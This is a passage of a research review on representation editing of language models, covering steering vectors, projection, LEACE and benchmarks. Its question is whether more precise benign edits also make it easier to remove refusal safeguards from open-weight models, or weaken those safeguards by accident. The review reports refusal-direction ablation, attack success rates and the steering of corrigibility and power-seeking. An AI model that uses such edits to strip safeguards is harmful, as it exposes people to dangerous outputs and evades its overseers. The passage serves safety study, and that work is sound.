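# How more precise editing of a model's representations affects the removal of safeguards from open-weight models

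## What is representation editing, and how is its precision measured?

Representation editing is a family of techniques that change a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, either directly or by changing its stored parameters. Researchers mostly use these techniques for ordinary purposes, such as making a chatbot's prose more formal, keeping it to an output format, reducing invented facts, or stopping it from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. The techniques are popular largely because they need little data and computing power compared with retraining.

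Most chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and representation editing can remove that behaviour. Safeguard removal, which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, is a particular worry for open-weight models because anyone can download, run and alter them. Meanwhile, much research aims to make benign edits more precise, so that an edit for tone changes only tone. That progress might carry over to safeguard removal, so that a method improved for tone or formatting would also remove refusals with fewer side effects. This carry-over, called transfer here, might be strong, partial or nearly absent, and measuring it requires knowing what an edit does to a model and how researchers score the result.

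### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand. These numbers are the model's activations. They exist only while the model runs, and they change with the input. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a typical chat model, that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. They stay the same from one conversation to the next unless somebody alters them.

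Most representation editing treats a list of *d* numbers as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Texts that share a property tend to have activations in the same part of the space. If formal texts lie in one region and casual texts in another, the straight line from the casual region to the formal one gives, at least roughly, the direction of formality. A steering vector is the list of numbers that describes such a line.

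The usual way to find it is to take two averages and subtract. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write *h* for an activation and *C* for a label that equals 1 when the trait is present and 0 when it is absent. With E for "average", the steering vector *s* is

s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of several thousand. Two formal texts give (6, 5) and (8, 3), and casual versions of the same texts give (3, 0) and (3, 2). The steering vector for formality is the formal average, (7, 4), minus the casual average, (3, 1), which is (4, 3). Subtracting pair by pair gives (3, 5) and (5, 1), which also average to (4, 3), an equivalence that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) spells out. The pair-by-pair subtraction also shows that neither pair differs by exactly (4, 3), which can't be seen from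 the averages alone. The vector is a compromise between the pairs, and it is a good one only when their differences point in much the same direction.

Steering vectors work better in some cases than in others, which has dampened enthusiasm for them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that their reliability depends on how cleanly the two groups of activations separate. Its measures include how closely individual examples align with the vector, and the size of the gap between the groups' averages relative to the spread within each group.

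How well steering works depends heavily on the trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 traits of writing style in two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using answers to everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Formal and informal tone were both among the ten most steerable traits in each model, along with bullet points and all-capitals emphasis. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the ten least steerable in each. Subbiah and her co-authors suggest that steering suits traits that affect a whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Many vectors also had a weaker effect when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries or emails. Formality is therefore a favourable example, and the arithmetic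 that follows makes the technique look somewhat better than it is.

### Adding a vector and projecting a direction out

The simplest edit adds the steering vector to the activation, after multiplying it by a strength α:

f(h) = h + αs

A negative α pushes the output towards casual prose instead. If the activation is (5, 0), the formality vector is (4, 3) and α is 0.5, the edit adds (2, 1.5) and the activation becomes (7, 1.5). Later layers all compute from this edited activation.

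Researchers choose the strength of an edit by trial and error. Subbiah and colleagues had a language model score each output from 0 to 100, once for how strongly it showed the trait and once for coherence. They report that a stronger edit expresses the trait more but eventually turns the text into repetition or nonsense. Combining up to four vectors lowered both scores, whichever way they combined them. Scores from a language model are convenient but not obviously trustworthy, so *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) adds human evaluation to the automated scoring of style edits.

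The other basic edit removes a direction instead of pushing along it. It needs a direction of length 1. The vector (4, 3) has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6). The component of an activation along this direction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and for the activation (5, 0) it is

5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4

Projection subtracts exactly that much of the direction:

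(5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 0) − (3.2, 2.4) = (1.8, −2.4)

The new component is 1.8 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.6 = 0, so nothing remains along the formality direction. Written generally, with ⟨h, s⟩ for the component, the edit is

f(h) = h − ⟨h, s⟩s

Scaling the vector to length 1 is important and easy to overlook. With the unscaled vector (4, 3), the component would be 20 and the edited activation would be (−75, −60), far from the original.

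Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so a formal text and a casual one stay as far apart as before. Projection instead removes each activation's entire component along the direction. The activation (5, 0) loses its component of 4 and the activation (0, 5) loses its component of 3, so both end with a component of zero and can no longer be distinguished along that direction.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) note in *Representation Surgery* that erasing the concept of toxicity from a model's activations may leave the model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, and could even make it produce toxic text more often. The usual aim is instead to steer the model towards harmless text. For steering, they considered edits that change only the activations of one kind of text, such as toxic text, to make their average match that of the other kind. They proved that, among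 such edits that combine a linear transformation with a shift, adding the difference between the two averages moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

### Refusal as a direction, and the role of open weights

The same arithmetic that changes formality can change refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depends largely on one direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction keeps a model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless ones. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is too vague. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off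 between refusing too little and refusing too much.

Who can act on such a finding depends on who has the model's weights. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can normally only exchange text with the model and cannot access its activations. Open weights give them that access. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that people can modify an open-weight model arbitrarily, use it without oversight and share copies that cannot be reliably recalled. They compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company returned GPT-4o, a closed model, to an earlier version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

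Open weights also let people make an edit permanent. Activation steering, a form of representation editing, changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so the edit lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. But projection is a linear operation, as is much of what a layer does, and Gaintseva and colleagues show that people can therefore build it into the weights. The edited model then runs at its original speed with no extra components, and anyone who downloads it gets the edit too.

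Altering models in this way carries higher stakes as the models become more capable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

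### What counts as a precise edit

Precision is the extent to which an edit changes its target trait and nothing else. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide it into efficacy, which is whether the target trait changed, and specificity, which is whether everything else stayed the same. Efficacy is easier to test because the person making the edit knows which trait it is meant to change, whereas "everything else" has no natural boundary. Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity into three kinds, according to how close the other behaviour is to the target and how demanding the test is.

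- **General specificity** concerns abilities unrelated to the trait, such as fluent writing, general knowledge and school mathematics.
- **Control specificity** concerns behaviour closely related to the trait, which an edit could plausibly disturb by accident.
- **Robust specificity** concerns that same related behaviour under changed conditions, above all under adversarial prompts that somebody has written to break it.

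Their main example is over-refusal, in which a model refuses innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An edit that reduces over-refusal has efficacy if the model now answers such questions. It has general specificity if the model's prose and test scores don't get worse, and control specificity if the model still refuses plainly worded harmful requests. Robust specificity requires that the model also refuses harmful requests that come with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse.

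Goyal and Daumé also apply the scheme outside safeguards, to edits that make a model follow a document supplied with the question when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. Here, control specificity means that the model still answers correctly from its own knowledge when no document is supplied, and robust specificity means that irrelevant or misleading passages do not lead it to wrong answers. For each kind of specificity, they test the original and edited models and report the difference.

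Most earlier work checked much less. Of the twelve methods and benchmarks Goyal and Daumé list, eight included some test of general specificity, usually fluency or scores on standard examinations. Two looked at closely related behaviour, and none tested robust specificity. This is a serious gap because, in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, edits to reduce over-refusal largely passed the general and control tests but still left models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

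### Effectiveness and entanglement

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) provides two single-number measures for comparing many methods. Its benchmark groups 18 datasets under nine headings, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour such as flattery, and reasoning. The researchers edit a model to target one heading, then test it on all nine.

Let *y* be the model's score on a dataset before the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y′* its score afterwards. Then

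Effectiveness = average over the target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

The denominator is the largest possible gain. If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.40, so the effectiveness is 0.5. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 also gives 0.5, because it is half of the possible gain. Siu and colleagues chose this scaling because a given gain is harder to achieve on a test where the model already does well. A drawback is that when an edit lowers the score, the same loss counts more if the starting score was higher. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives −1, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 gives −0.25.

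For refusal, the score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. An effectiveness of 0.5 means that the edit has closed half the gap between the model's original rate and 100%. High effectiveness is desirable when someone is adjusting tone, but for someone defending a safeguard it measures the damage. The shared scale lets us check whether a method that scores well on one kind of target also scores well on the other, although Siu and colleagues advise caution when comparing targets because their starting scores differ.

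Entanglement is the size of the unintended changes that an edit causes in other behaviours. Siu and colleagues calculate it as

Entanglement = √( average over all other datasets of (y′ − y)² )

Suppose an edit for formality shifts the scores on three unrelated datasets by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.04. The squares are 0.0004, 0.0100 and 0.0016, their average is 0.0040, and the square root of that average is about 0.063. The ordinary average of the three drifts is 0.053. Squaring gives the large drift extra weight, which seems right if one badly damaged behaviour is worse than several slightly disturbed ones.

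This formula deliberately has no denominator. If drift were scaled the way effectiveness is, a drift of one percentage point on a test where the model already scores 99% would count the same as a rise from 0% to 100% on another test. Unscaled drifts show how large the changes are in practice.

The entanglement measure has two limitations. Squaring discards the sign of a change, so an edit that makes a model less prone to flattery gets the same penalty as one that makes it more prone by the same amount. The measure also covers only the behaviours tested. The refusal dataset in SteeringSafety consists of openly harmful questions without jailbreaks, so it tests what Goyal and Daumé call control specificity. An edit could therefore have low entanglement and still lack robust specificity.

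Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to get a rough measure of precision. The two worked examples above would give 0.5 / 0.063, or about 7.9. The ratio needs to be reported with both of its parts because a weak edit can still score well. An edit with an effectiveness of 0.05 and an entanglement of 0.005 has a ratio of 10, but few people would want an edit with so little effect.

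### The smallest edit that erases a trait

Benchmarks measure an edit's side effects after the fact. More theoretical work tries to limit them in advance by finding the smallest edit that achieves a given goal. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved this problem exactly for erasure. One motive was fairness, since they wanted to be able to stop a classifier from using a person's gender or race. The other was interpretability, since removing a concept and watching what changes can show what a model uses it for.

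The goal is to make a trait linearly undetectable. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and decides based on the total. A trait is linearly undetectable when no such classifier can do better than one that ignores the activation and always makes the same guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when every group has the same average activation. The reason is that the average of a weighted sum over a group equals the weighted sum of the group's average activation. So if formal and casual texts have the same average activation, every weighted sum has the same average for both groups.

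Many edits meet this condition, including setting all activations to zero, which destroys the model. Among edits that consist of a linear transformation and a shift, LEACE meets it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

A four-point example from their appendix shows how this differs from plain projection. Let the first number in an activation record length, with 1 for a long text and −1 for a short one. Let the second number be the first number plus a formality label, which is 1 for formal and −1 for casual. The four possible texts then have these activations:

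| Text | Original | After plain projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Long, casual | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, formal | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Short, casual | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

The formal average is (0, 1) and the casual average is (0, −1), so the steering vector points along the second number, and plain projection sets that number to zero. This removes formality, but it also removes the information about length that the second number carried, which would impair any later part of the model that relied on it there. LEACE makes formal and casual texts just as indistinguishable, but it replaces the second number with the best estimate of it from the first. The edit is half the size, and the length information survives in both numbers. For real activations, LEACE first rescales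 the space so that all directions vary equally and independently, then projects out the trait and reverses the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues tested this by using BERT, an older language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies. After they erased gender from BERT's activations, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they trained a new classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

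In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues measured collateral damage more directly. They erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an earlier method that ignores correlations among the activations. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Both methods make parts of speech linearly undetectable, so the extra 1.51 bits per byte from the earlier method look like damage to other things.

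The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the trait after the edit, and the later layers of a language model are also nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit could hide a trait from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the other information in the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Gaintseva and colleagues proved that plain projection, a common heuristic, is a special case of LEACE. The two are equivalent when the activations average to zero, every direction varies by the same amount, and no two directions are correlated. Under those conditions the rescaling step does nothing, and the LEACE formula reduces to h − ⟨h, s⟩s, where *s* points along the difference between two averages. The four texts above don't meet the conditions because the two numbers in each activation tend to rise and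 fall together, so plain projection changes the activations twice as much as necessary. The theorem thus justifies plain projection under those conditions and shows that its imprecision comes from correlations between the target trait and everything else.

Gaintseva and colleagues' own method, MidSteer, extends the least-change idea from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. The standard way to replace a concept is to subtract its component twice instead of once, which turns a component of 4 into −4. This also turns the second concept into the first. When they used the standard edit to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, requests for motorcycles produced horses, and the score for how well those pictures matched the word "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9. With MidSteer, the score stayed at 70.7, horses still became motorcycles about as reliably, and pictures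 of cows changed less. A language model behaved in much the same way. After the standard edit, a request for a short story about a motorcycle produced one about an old stallion.

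## Do methods that steer better for benign purposes also remove refusals better?

Methods that steer better for benign purposes sometimes remove refusals better too, but the evidence is thin. Few papers test this directly by using an improved method both on an ordinary trait and to suppress refusal, then comparing each result with an older method's. Most of those that do report that refusals also become somewhat easier to suppress, but the gains vary from model to model and are often too small to trust given the number of requests tested. In one case, a change that helped with two other behaviours made refusal suppression much weaker.

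### A small, unstable part of the steering vector

The clearest argument for expecting better steering methods to also remove refusals better comes from *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026). Steering vectors built by subtracting one average activation from another are known to push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues attribute this to the model being more sensitive to some directions in activation space than others. A tiny change to the vector along a few directions alters the output a great deal, and differently for each input, while changes along most others have mild, steady effects. Subtracting averages does not remove the sensitive directions, so the vector contains a little of them.

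They measure this sensitivity as curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the model's error changes as one moves in a given direction. Invented numbers for formality show why a small component can matter so much. Suppose a formality vector has a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 100, and a component of 5 along a direction with curvature 1. Its squared length is 1² + 5² = 26, of which the sensitive component makes up 1/26, or about 4%. Each component adds its square times the curvature of its direction:

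100 × 1² + 1 × 5² = 100 + 25 = 125

So the sensitive component accounts for 4% of the vector's squared length but 80% of its curvature. Removing it leaves (0, 5), which points in almost the same direction as the original vector (cosine similarity 0.98), but the curvature per unit of squared length falls from 4.8 to 1.

In the three models that Azizi and colleagues studied, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the sensitive part typically made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. They subtract it to get a "cleaned" vector. Steering with the sensitive part alone pushed the models away from the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and position in the network. Random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so this result is weaker evidence against the sensitive part than it seems. The effect on longer outputs is better evidence.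 In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the sensitive part, which was 2.6% of the squared length, made the steered model's word predictions three to four times closer to those of the unedited model.

The cleaned vector also beat the standard one in all 25 conditions where the models wrote open-ended text. The three tasks were writing with positive sentiment, correcting a user's misconception instead of agreeing with it, and refusing harmful requests more reliably. The 25 results are not independent, since they come from the same three models and three tasks, and the margins vary widely. In one Mistral-7B condition, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. On misconceptions, the cleaned vector often did better only by damaging honesty less than the standard one. When the researchers repeated the ten misconception conditions with 200 prompts each, the cleaned vector stayed ahead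 in all ten, by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The differences were largest when the aim was to strengthen refusal. Unedited, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The standard vector lowered that figure to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. In the four conditions where the standard vector had lowered refusal, Azizi and colleagues also tested it with its sign reversed, in case it had simply pointed the wrong way. The cleaned vector still produced a refusal rate 23 to 38 percentage points higher than the reversed one.

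### The cleaned vector and refusal suppression

In a short test, Azizi and colleagues used the same vectors to suppress refusal. A language model graded each answer as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. Qwen2.5-7B complied fully or partially with 80% of 50 harmful requests with the cleaned vector, and 68% with the standard vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 40% and 33% of 100 requests. The rates of full compliance alone were 66% and 56% for Qwen, but 3% and 2% for Llama, so nearly all of the difference for Llama came from partial answers.

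Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. With *p₁* and *p₂* for the two rates and *n* for the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For Qwen this gives

√( 0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.68 × 0.32/50 ) = √0.00755 ≈ 0.087

and for Llama

√( 0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.33 × 0.67/100 ) = √0.00461 ≈ 0.068

The 12-point difference on Qwen is 1.4 standard errors and the 7-point difference on Llama is 1.0, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The 95% intervals run from −5 to 29 points on Qwen and from −6 to 20 on Llama, so both include zero as well as effects large enough to worry about. Pooling the two models, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a difference of 8.9 points with a standard error of 5.4, or 1.7 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference on Qwen and a 7-point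 difference on Llama, the researchers would have needed about 200 and 740 requests per vector, respectively.

If both vectors were tested on the same requests, which seems likely, comparing the results request by request might be more precise than this calculation. The published percentages for the standard vector on Qwen add up to only 92%, which leaves 4 of its 50 answers unaccounted for. If none of the four was a refusal, the standard vector's rate would be 76% and the gap would shrink to 4 points.

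The effect of the sensitive part on its own is a stronger reason to expect that methods that steer better for benign purposes also remove refusals better. When it was used to suppress refusal, Llama refused every request, up from 92% for the unedited model. Qwen fully complied with 2% of requests, the same as the unedited model, and the 40% of its answers that partially complied were incoherent. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the sensitive part is noise whichever way someone steers. If they are right, removing it should help with any target, including refusal suppression. But the evidence on refusal suppression comes from two models of similar size, and other ways of improving a steering vector may have nothing to do with noise.

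### Letting the edit vary with the input

Another line of work varies the steering vector with the input. Suppose making an email formal requires a shift of (4, 0), while making an essay formal requires (0, 4). The average is (2, 2), which moves each kind of text halfway in the right direction and adds an equally large shift in an irrelevant one. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the examples into clusters, computes a shift for each pair of matching clusters, and blends the shifts according to which clusters an activation lies near. An email whose blend was 90% email shift and 10% essay shift would move by (3.6, 0.4).

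They tested the method on three targets:

- **Refusal suppression.** On seven open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose by 1.0 to 6.7 percentage points over a single added vector, or 4.7 points on average. The test set had about 104 harmful requests, so the gains amount to between one and seven extra answers per model. When the researchers projected a direction out instead of adding one, the gains reached about 5 points.
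- **Toxicity reduction.** On three models, the method left fewer toxic continuations than an earlier method, Linear-AcT. The largest improvement was on Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 1.80% to 1.03%, a relative reduction of 43%. The unedited model's rate was 3.43%.
- **Image style.** Forty-four people compared pictures from an image generator steered with each method. They preferred the new method's rendering of a "cyberpunk" style 54% of the time and of a sketch style 79% of the time. They also found its pictures more faithful to the caption in 60% and 63% of comparisons.

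The 43% reduction and the 4.7-point gain are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Both targets can be scored by the share of remaining failures that the new method eliminates, where a failure is either a toxic continuation or a harmful request that the edited model still refuses. The new method eliminates 21% to 43% of failures on toxicity and 17% to 78% on refusal suppression with an added vector. By this measure, the improvement was about as large for refusal suppression as for toxicity.

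However, the refusal gains are probably inflated. In an appendix, the researchers report the attack success rate for different numbers of clusters, and the best scores match those in the main results. This suggests that they chose the number of clusters using the same requests on which they report the gain. With one cluster, the new method is identical to the old one, so the best result over several choices can't be lower than the old method's score, and any chance increase over that score counts as an improvement.

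In a later paper with some of the same authors, *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) chose each method's settings on one set of harmful requests and tested on 100 others. The cluster method's advantage over a single vector shrank from 6.7 points to 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B, from 3.8 to 1.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9 to 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. The requests and the grader also changed, so this isn't an exact replication, but we would expect a smaller advantage if the earlier selection had inflated the method's results.

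The new method in that paper uses individual examples instead of clusters. It moves the activation towards each example of the wanted behaviour and away from each example of the unwanted behaviour, giving more weight to nearby examples. Compared with a single vector, it raised the attack success rate by 10 points on Gemma, 5 on Qwen and 0 on Llama. By the same calculation as before, the 10-point gain is 1.8 standard errors.

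Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues also tested six other behaviours on Gemma, using multiple-choice questions and an instruction that discouraged the behaviour. Compared with a single vector, their method raised the probability of the targeted answer by an extra 11.0 points for hallucination, 9.6 for corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction) and 8.9 for preferring immediate rewards. For the other three behaviours the advantage was less than one point, and on two of those, sycophancy and survival instinct, no method had much effect. These targets are not quite benign, since hardly anyone wants a model to hallucinate more, but the results show that a better method's advantage depends on the target.

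The same paper contains the best evidence that better steering for benign purposes doesn't automatically bring better refusal removal. On Gemma, switching to an approximate version of the paper's method raised corrigibility from 43.5% to 51.8% and willingness to coordinate with other AIs from 40.2% to 42.2%, though it slightly weakened the effect on hallucination and immediate rewards. The switch also cut the attack success rate from 86% to 55% on Gemma, from 96% to 22% on Qwen, and from 94% to 3% on Llama. The researchers chose separate settings for each version, under a limit on how much fluency the model could lose, so the approximation may not explain the whole fall. Still, a change that improves steering on two targets can make refusal removal much less effective.

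An older method in the comparison, called Curveball, shows a similar split. It did about as well as a single vector on four of the six behaviours and worse on the other two, but its attack success rate was at most 2% on any of the three models, compared with 76% to 94% for a single vector. On Gemma and Qwen, it achieved high attack success rates only by exceeding the limit on lost fluency. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Curveball because this test allowed only 256 examples, while its developers had used 1,500 to 2,000.

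### Differences between targets

Researchers who introduce a method have an interest in its success, so a comparison of existing methods is useful here. For SteeringSafety, the benchmark whose effectiveness and entanglement measures came up earlier, Siu and colleagues tested five existing methods with a common procedure. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as their main models and edited each one to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias.

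Refusal was easier to steer than bias or hallucination. The most effective methods closed more than half of the available gap on Llama and Qwen, though not on Gemma. Even successful edits closed less than 20% of the gap on bias. Edits barely reduced hallucination (inventing unsupported facts) in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by about 50%.

Siu and colleagues warn against concluding that harmful edits are easier than helpful ones. The unedited models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests and already did well on the bias tests, so edits had more room to reduce refusal than to improve bias scores. The benchmark also doesn't test strengthening refusal, because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything. Results from Azizi and colleagues suggest that how much strengthening refusal causes over-refusal depends on the vector. On 100 harmless questions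 that resemble dangerous ones, their standard vector raised Qwen's false refusals from 4% to 16%, and the cleaned one raised them to 11%.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found large differences between targets when it compared steering with prompting the model for the same behaviour. Hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and steering did well at inducing power-seeking and sycophancy. For roles such as a doctor or Marie Curie, steering did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting. Part of this contrast may come from the prompting baseline, since chat models are trained against several of the undesirable behaviours and may not produce them on request, but readily play a doctor. Even so, a method's average score over many harmless traits could be a poor guide to its effect on refusal.

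SteeringSafety also directly tests conditional steering, a refinement meant to make edits more precise by applying them only when the prompt resembles those the edit is meant for. For refusal suppression, conditional steering was as effective as unrestricted steering while reducing entanglement to near that of a more cautious version. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement. It did worse for bias, because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary prompts that the edit was often active at the wrong time. The refinement therefore helped with refusal suppression and with one of the two benign targets.

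Suppressing refusal with these methods also changed results under nearly all of the benchmark's nine headings, with expert-level reasoning the one clear exception. Most consistently, it made models more prone to flattery and to prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Other effects differed between models. Llama agreed with toxic statements far more often and did much worse on commonsense morality questions, whereas Qwen hardly changed on either.

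### Whether the same methods do well on each target

If general steering skill drove the results, methods that did well on bias or hallucination should also do well on refusal. Siu and colleagues report no stable ordering across targets. Their published ratios of effectiveness to entanglement allow a more exact check with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* methods, and *d* for the difference between a method's positions in the two rankings, it is

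ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On Llama, the five methods' positions for refusal and bias differ by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 places. The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Model | Refusal and bias | Refusal and hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B (four methods) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

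Only four methods can be compared on Gemma because the table of ratios has no refusal entry for the fifth. Most of Gemma's remaining ratios for refusal and hallucination are close to zero or negative, so small fluctuations determine how the methods rank, and Gemma's two correlations deserve little weight.

The other four are all positive, which fits partial transfer, but five methods are too few to be sure. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 12% of the time. They would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. The methods are also not fully independent, since some find their directions in the same way and differ mainly in how they apply them.

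The rankings don't look like pure noise, though, because the order of methods for each target stayed much the same when Siu and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that methods based on averages do best when a single line separates the two groups of activations. A single line may separate them for refusal, which is a fairly sharp choice between answering and not answering, but hallucination probably covers several different behaviors. They stress that they can't distinguish this explanation from others with their data.

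A correlation across existing methods shows whether methods that work well for one target tend to work well for another. It doesn't show whether improving a given method for tone or formatting would also improve it for refusal suppression. The before-and-after comparisons in the method papers address that question more directly, but they have a different problem.

### Missing results

Many papers on better steering don't test refusal suppression. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) introduces a method that gives more weight to the examples that best express a trait. The paper reports that this method outperforms earlier ones at reducing toxicity, including chosen objects in a text and increasing truthfulness. These results don't show whether it would also suppress refusals better.

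Other papers test only whether steering strengthens safeguards, not whether it removes them. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports stronger and more stable results in reducing toxicity, preventing jailbreaks and controlling style. It warns that tighter control could also make it easier to produce subtle harmful content, such as persuasive misinformation. This concern is reasonable, but better jailbreak prevention is only indirect evidence about how well a method would remove refusals.

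Gaps like these probably aren't random, so they may bias the evidence. Refusal suppression is a popular demonstration of steering, so researchers have a reason to include it when their method does well on it, and can easily report something else when their method does no better than the old one. Suppose that 70 new methods improve benign steering and exactly half of them also improve refusal suppression. If all 35 successes are reported but only 7 of the 35 failures are, a reader will find 42 papers covering both targets and see transfer in 83% of them, although the true rate is 50%. The failures reported in *Kernelized Activation Steering* are valuable for this reason, although the clearest of them concern an approximation and a rival method. The paper's main method matches or beats a single vector in the main comparisons, and falls behind it on Llama in a side test where each edit was built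 from only one pair of examples.

Caution about misuse could bias published results in the opposite direction. Some researchers may find that their method removes refusals very well and withhold the result, or may never run the test because they don't want to learn how to remove refusals. Nobody has measured how common either omission is, so there is no sound way to correct the published gains for them.

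## Do benign edits weaken safeguards without anyone intending it?

Benign edits often weaken safeguards by accident, sometimes badly. In experiments on open-weight models, edits meant to enforce an output format, reduce false refusals or make a model more willing to accept correction also made it answer harmful requests more often. The effect varies widely with the model and the trait being edited, and a few edits have left refusals intact or strengthened them.

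Unlike transfer, accidental damage happens when an edit aimed at something else also weakens refusal. Azizi and colleagues deliberately used their cleaned vector to suppress refusal, so their result isn't accidental damage. Because accidental damage comes from imprecision, more precise methods should reduce it, but they could also make deliberate removal cleaner. Evidence of accidental damage therefore shows that refusal is easy to disturb, but it doesn't show that transfer happens.

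### Steering for compliance and for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a company that steers a model to make it more useful and then offers it to the public. Users can send text but can't see or change the steering. The researchers built two kinds of steering vector using only harmless data. Compliance steering aims to reduce refusals of everyday requests. JSON steering makes the model answer in JSON, a format other software can read. They applied both to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, then sent each model 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak.

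Both kinds of steering did what they were for. With compliance steering, refusals of harmless requests fell from 9% to 6% on Llama-2, from 2% to 0% on Llama-3 and from 18% to 1% on Gemma. With JSON steering, the share of valid JSON answers rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the attack success rate also rose in every case:

| Model | Unedited | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|
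| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 16% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2% | 38.5% | 20% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% |

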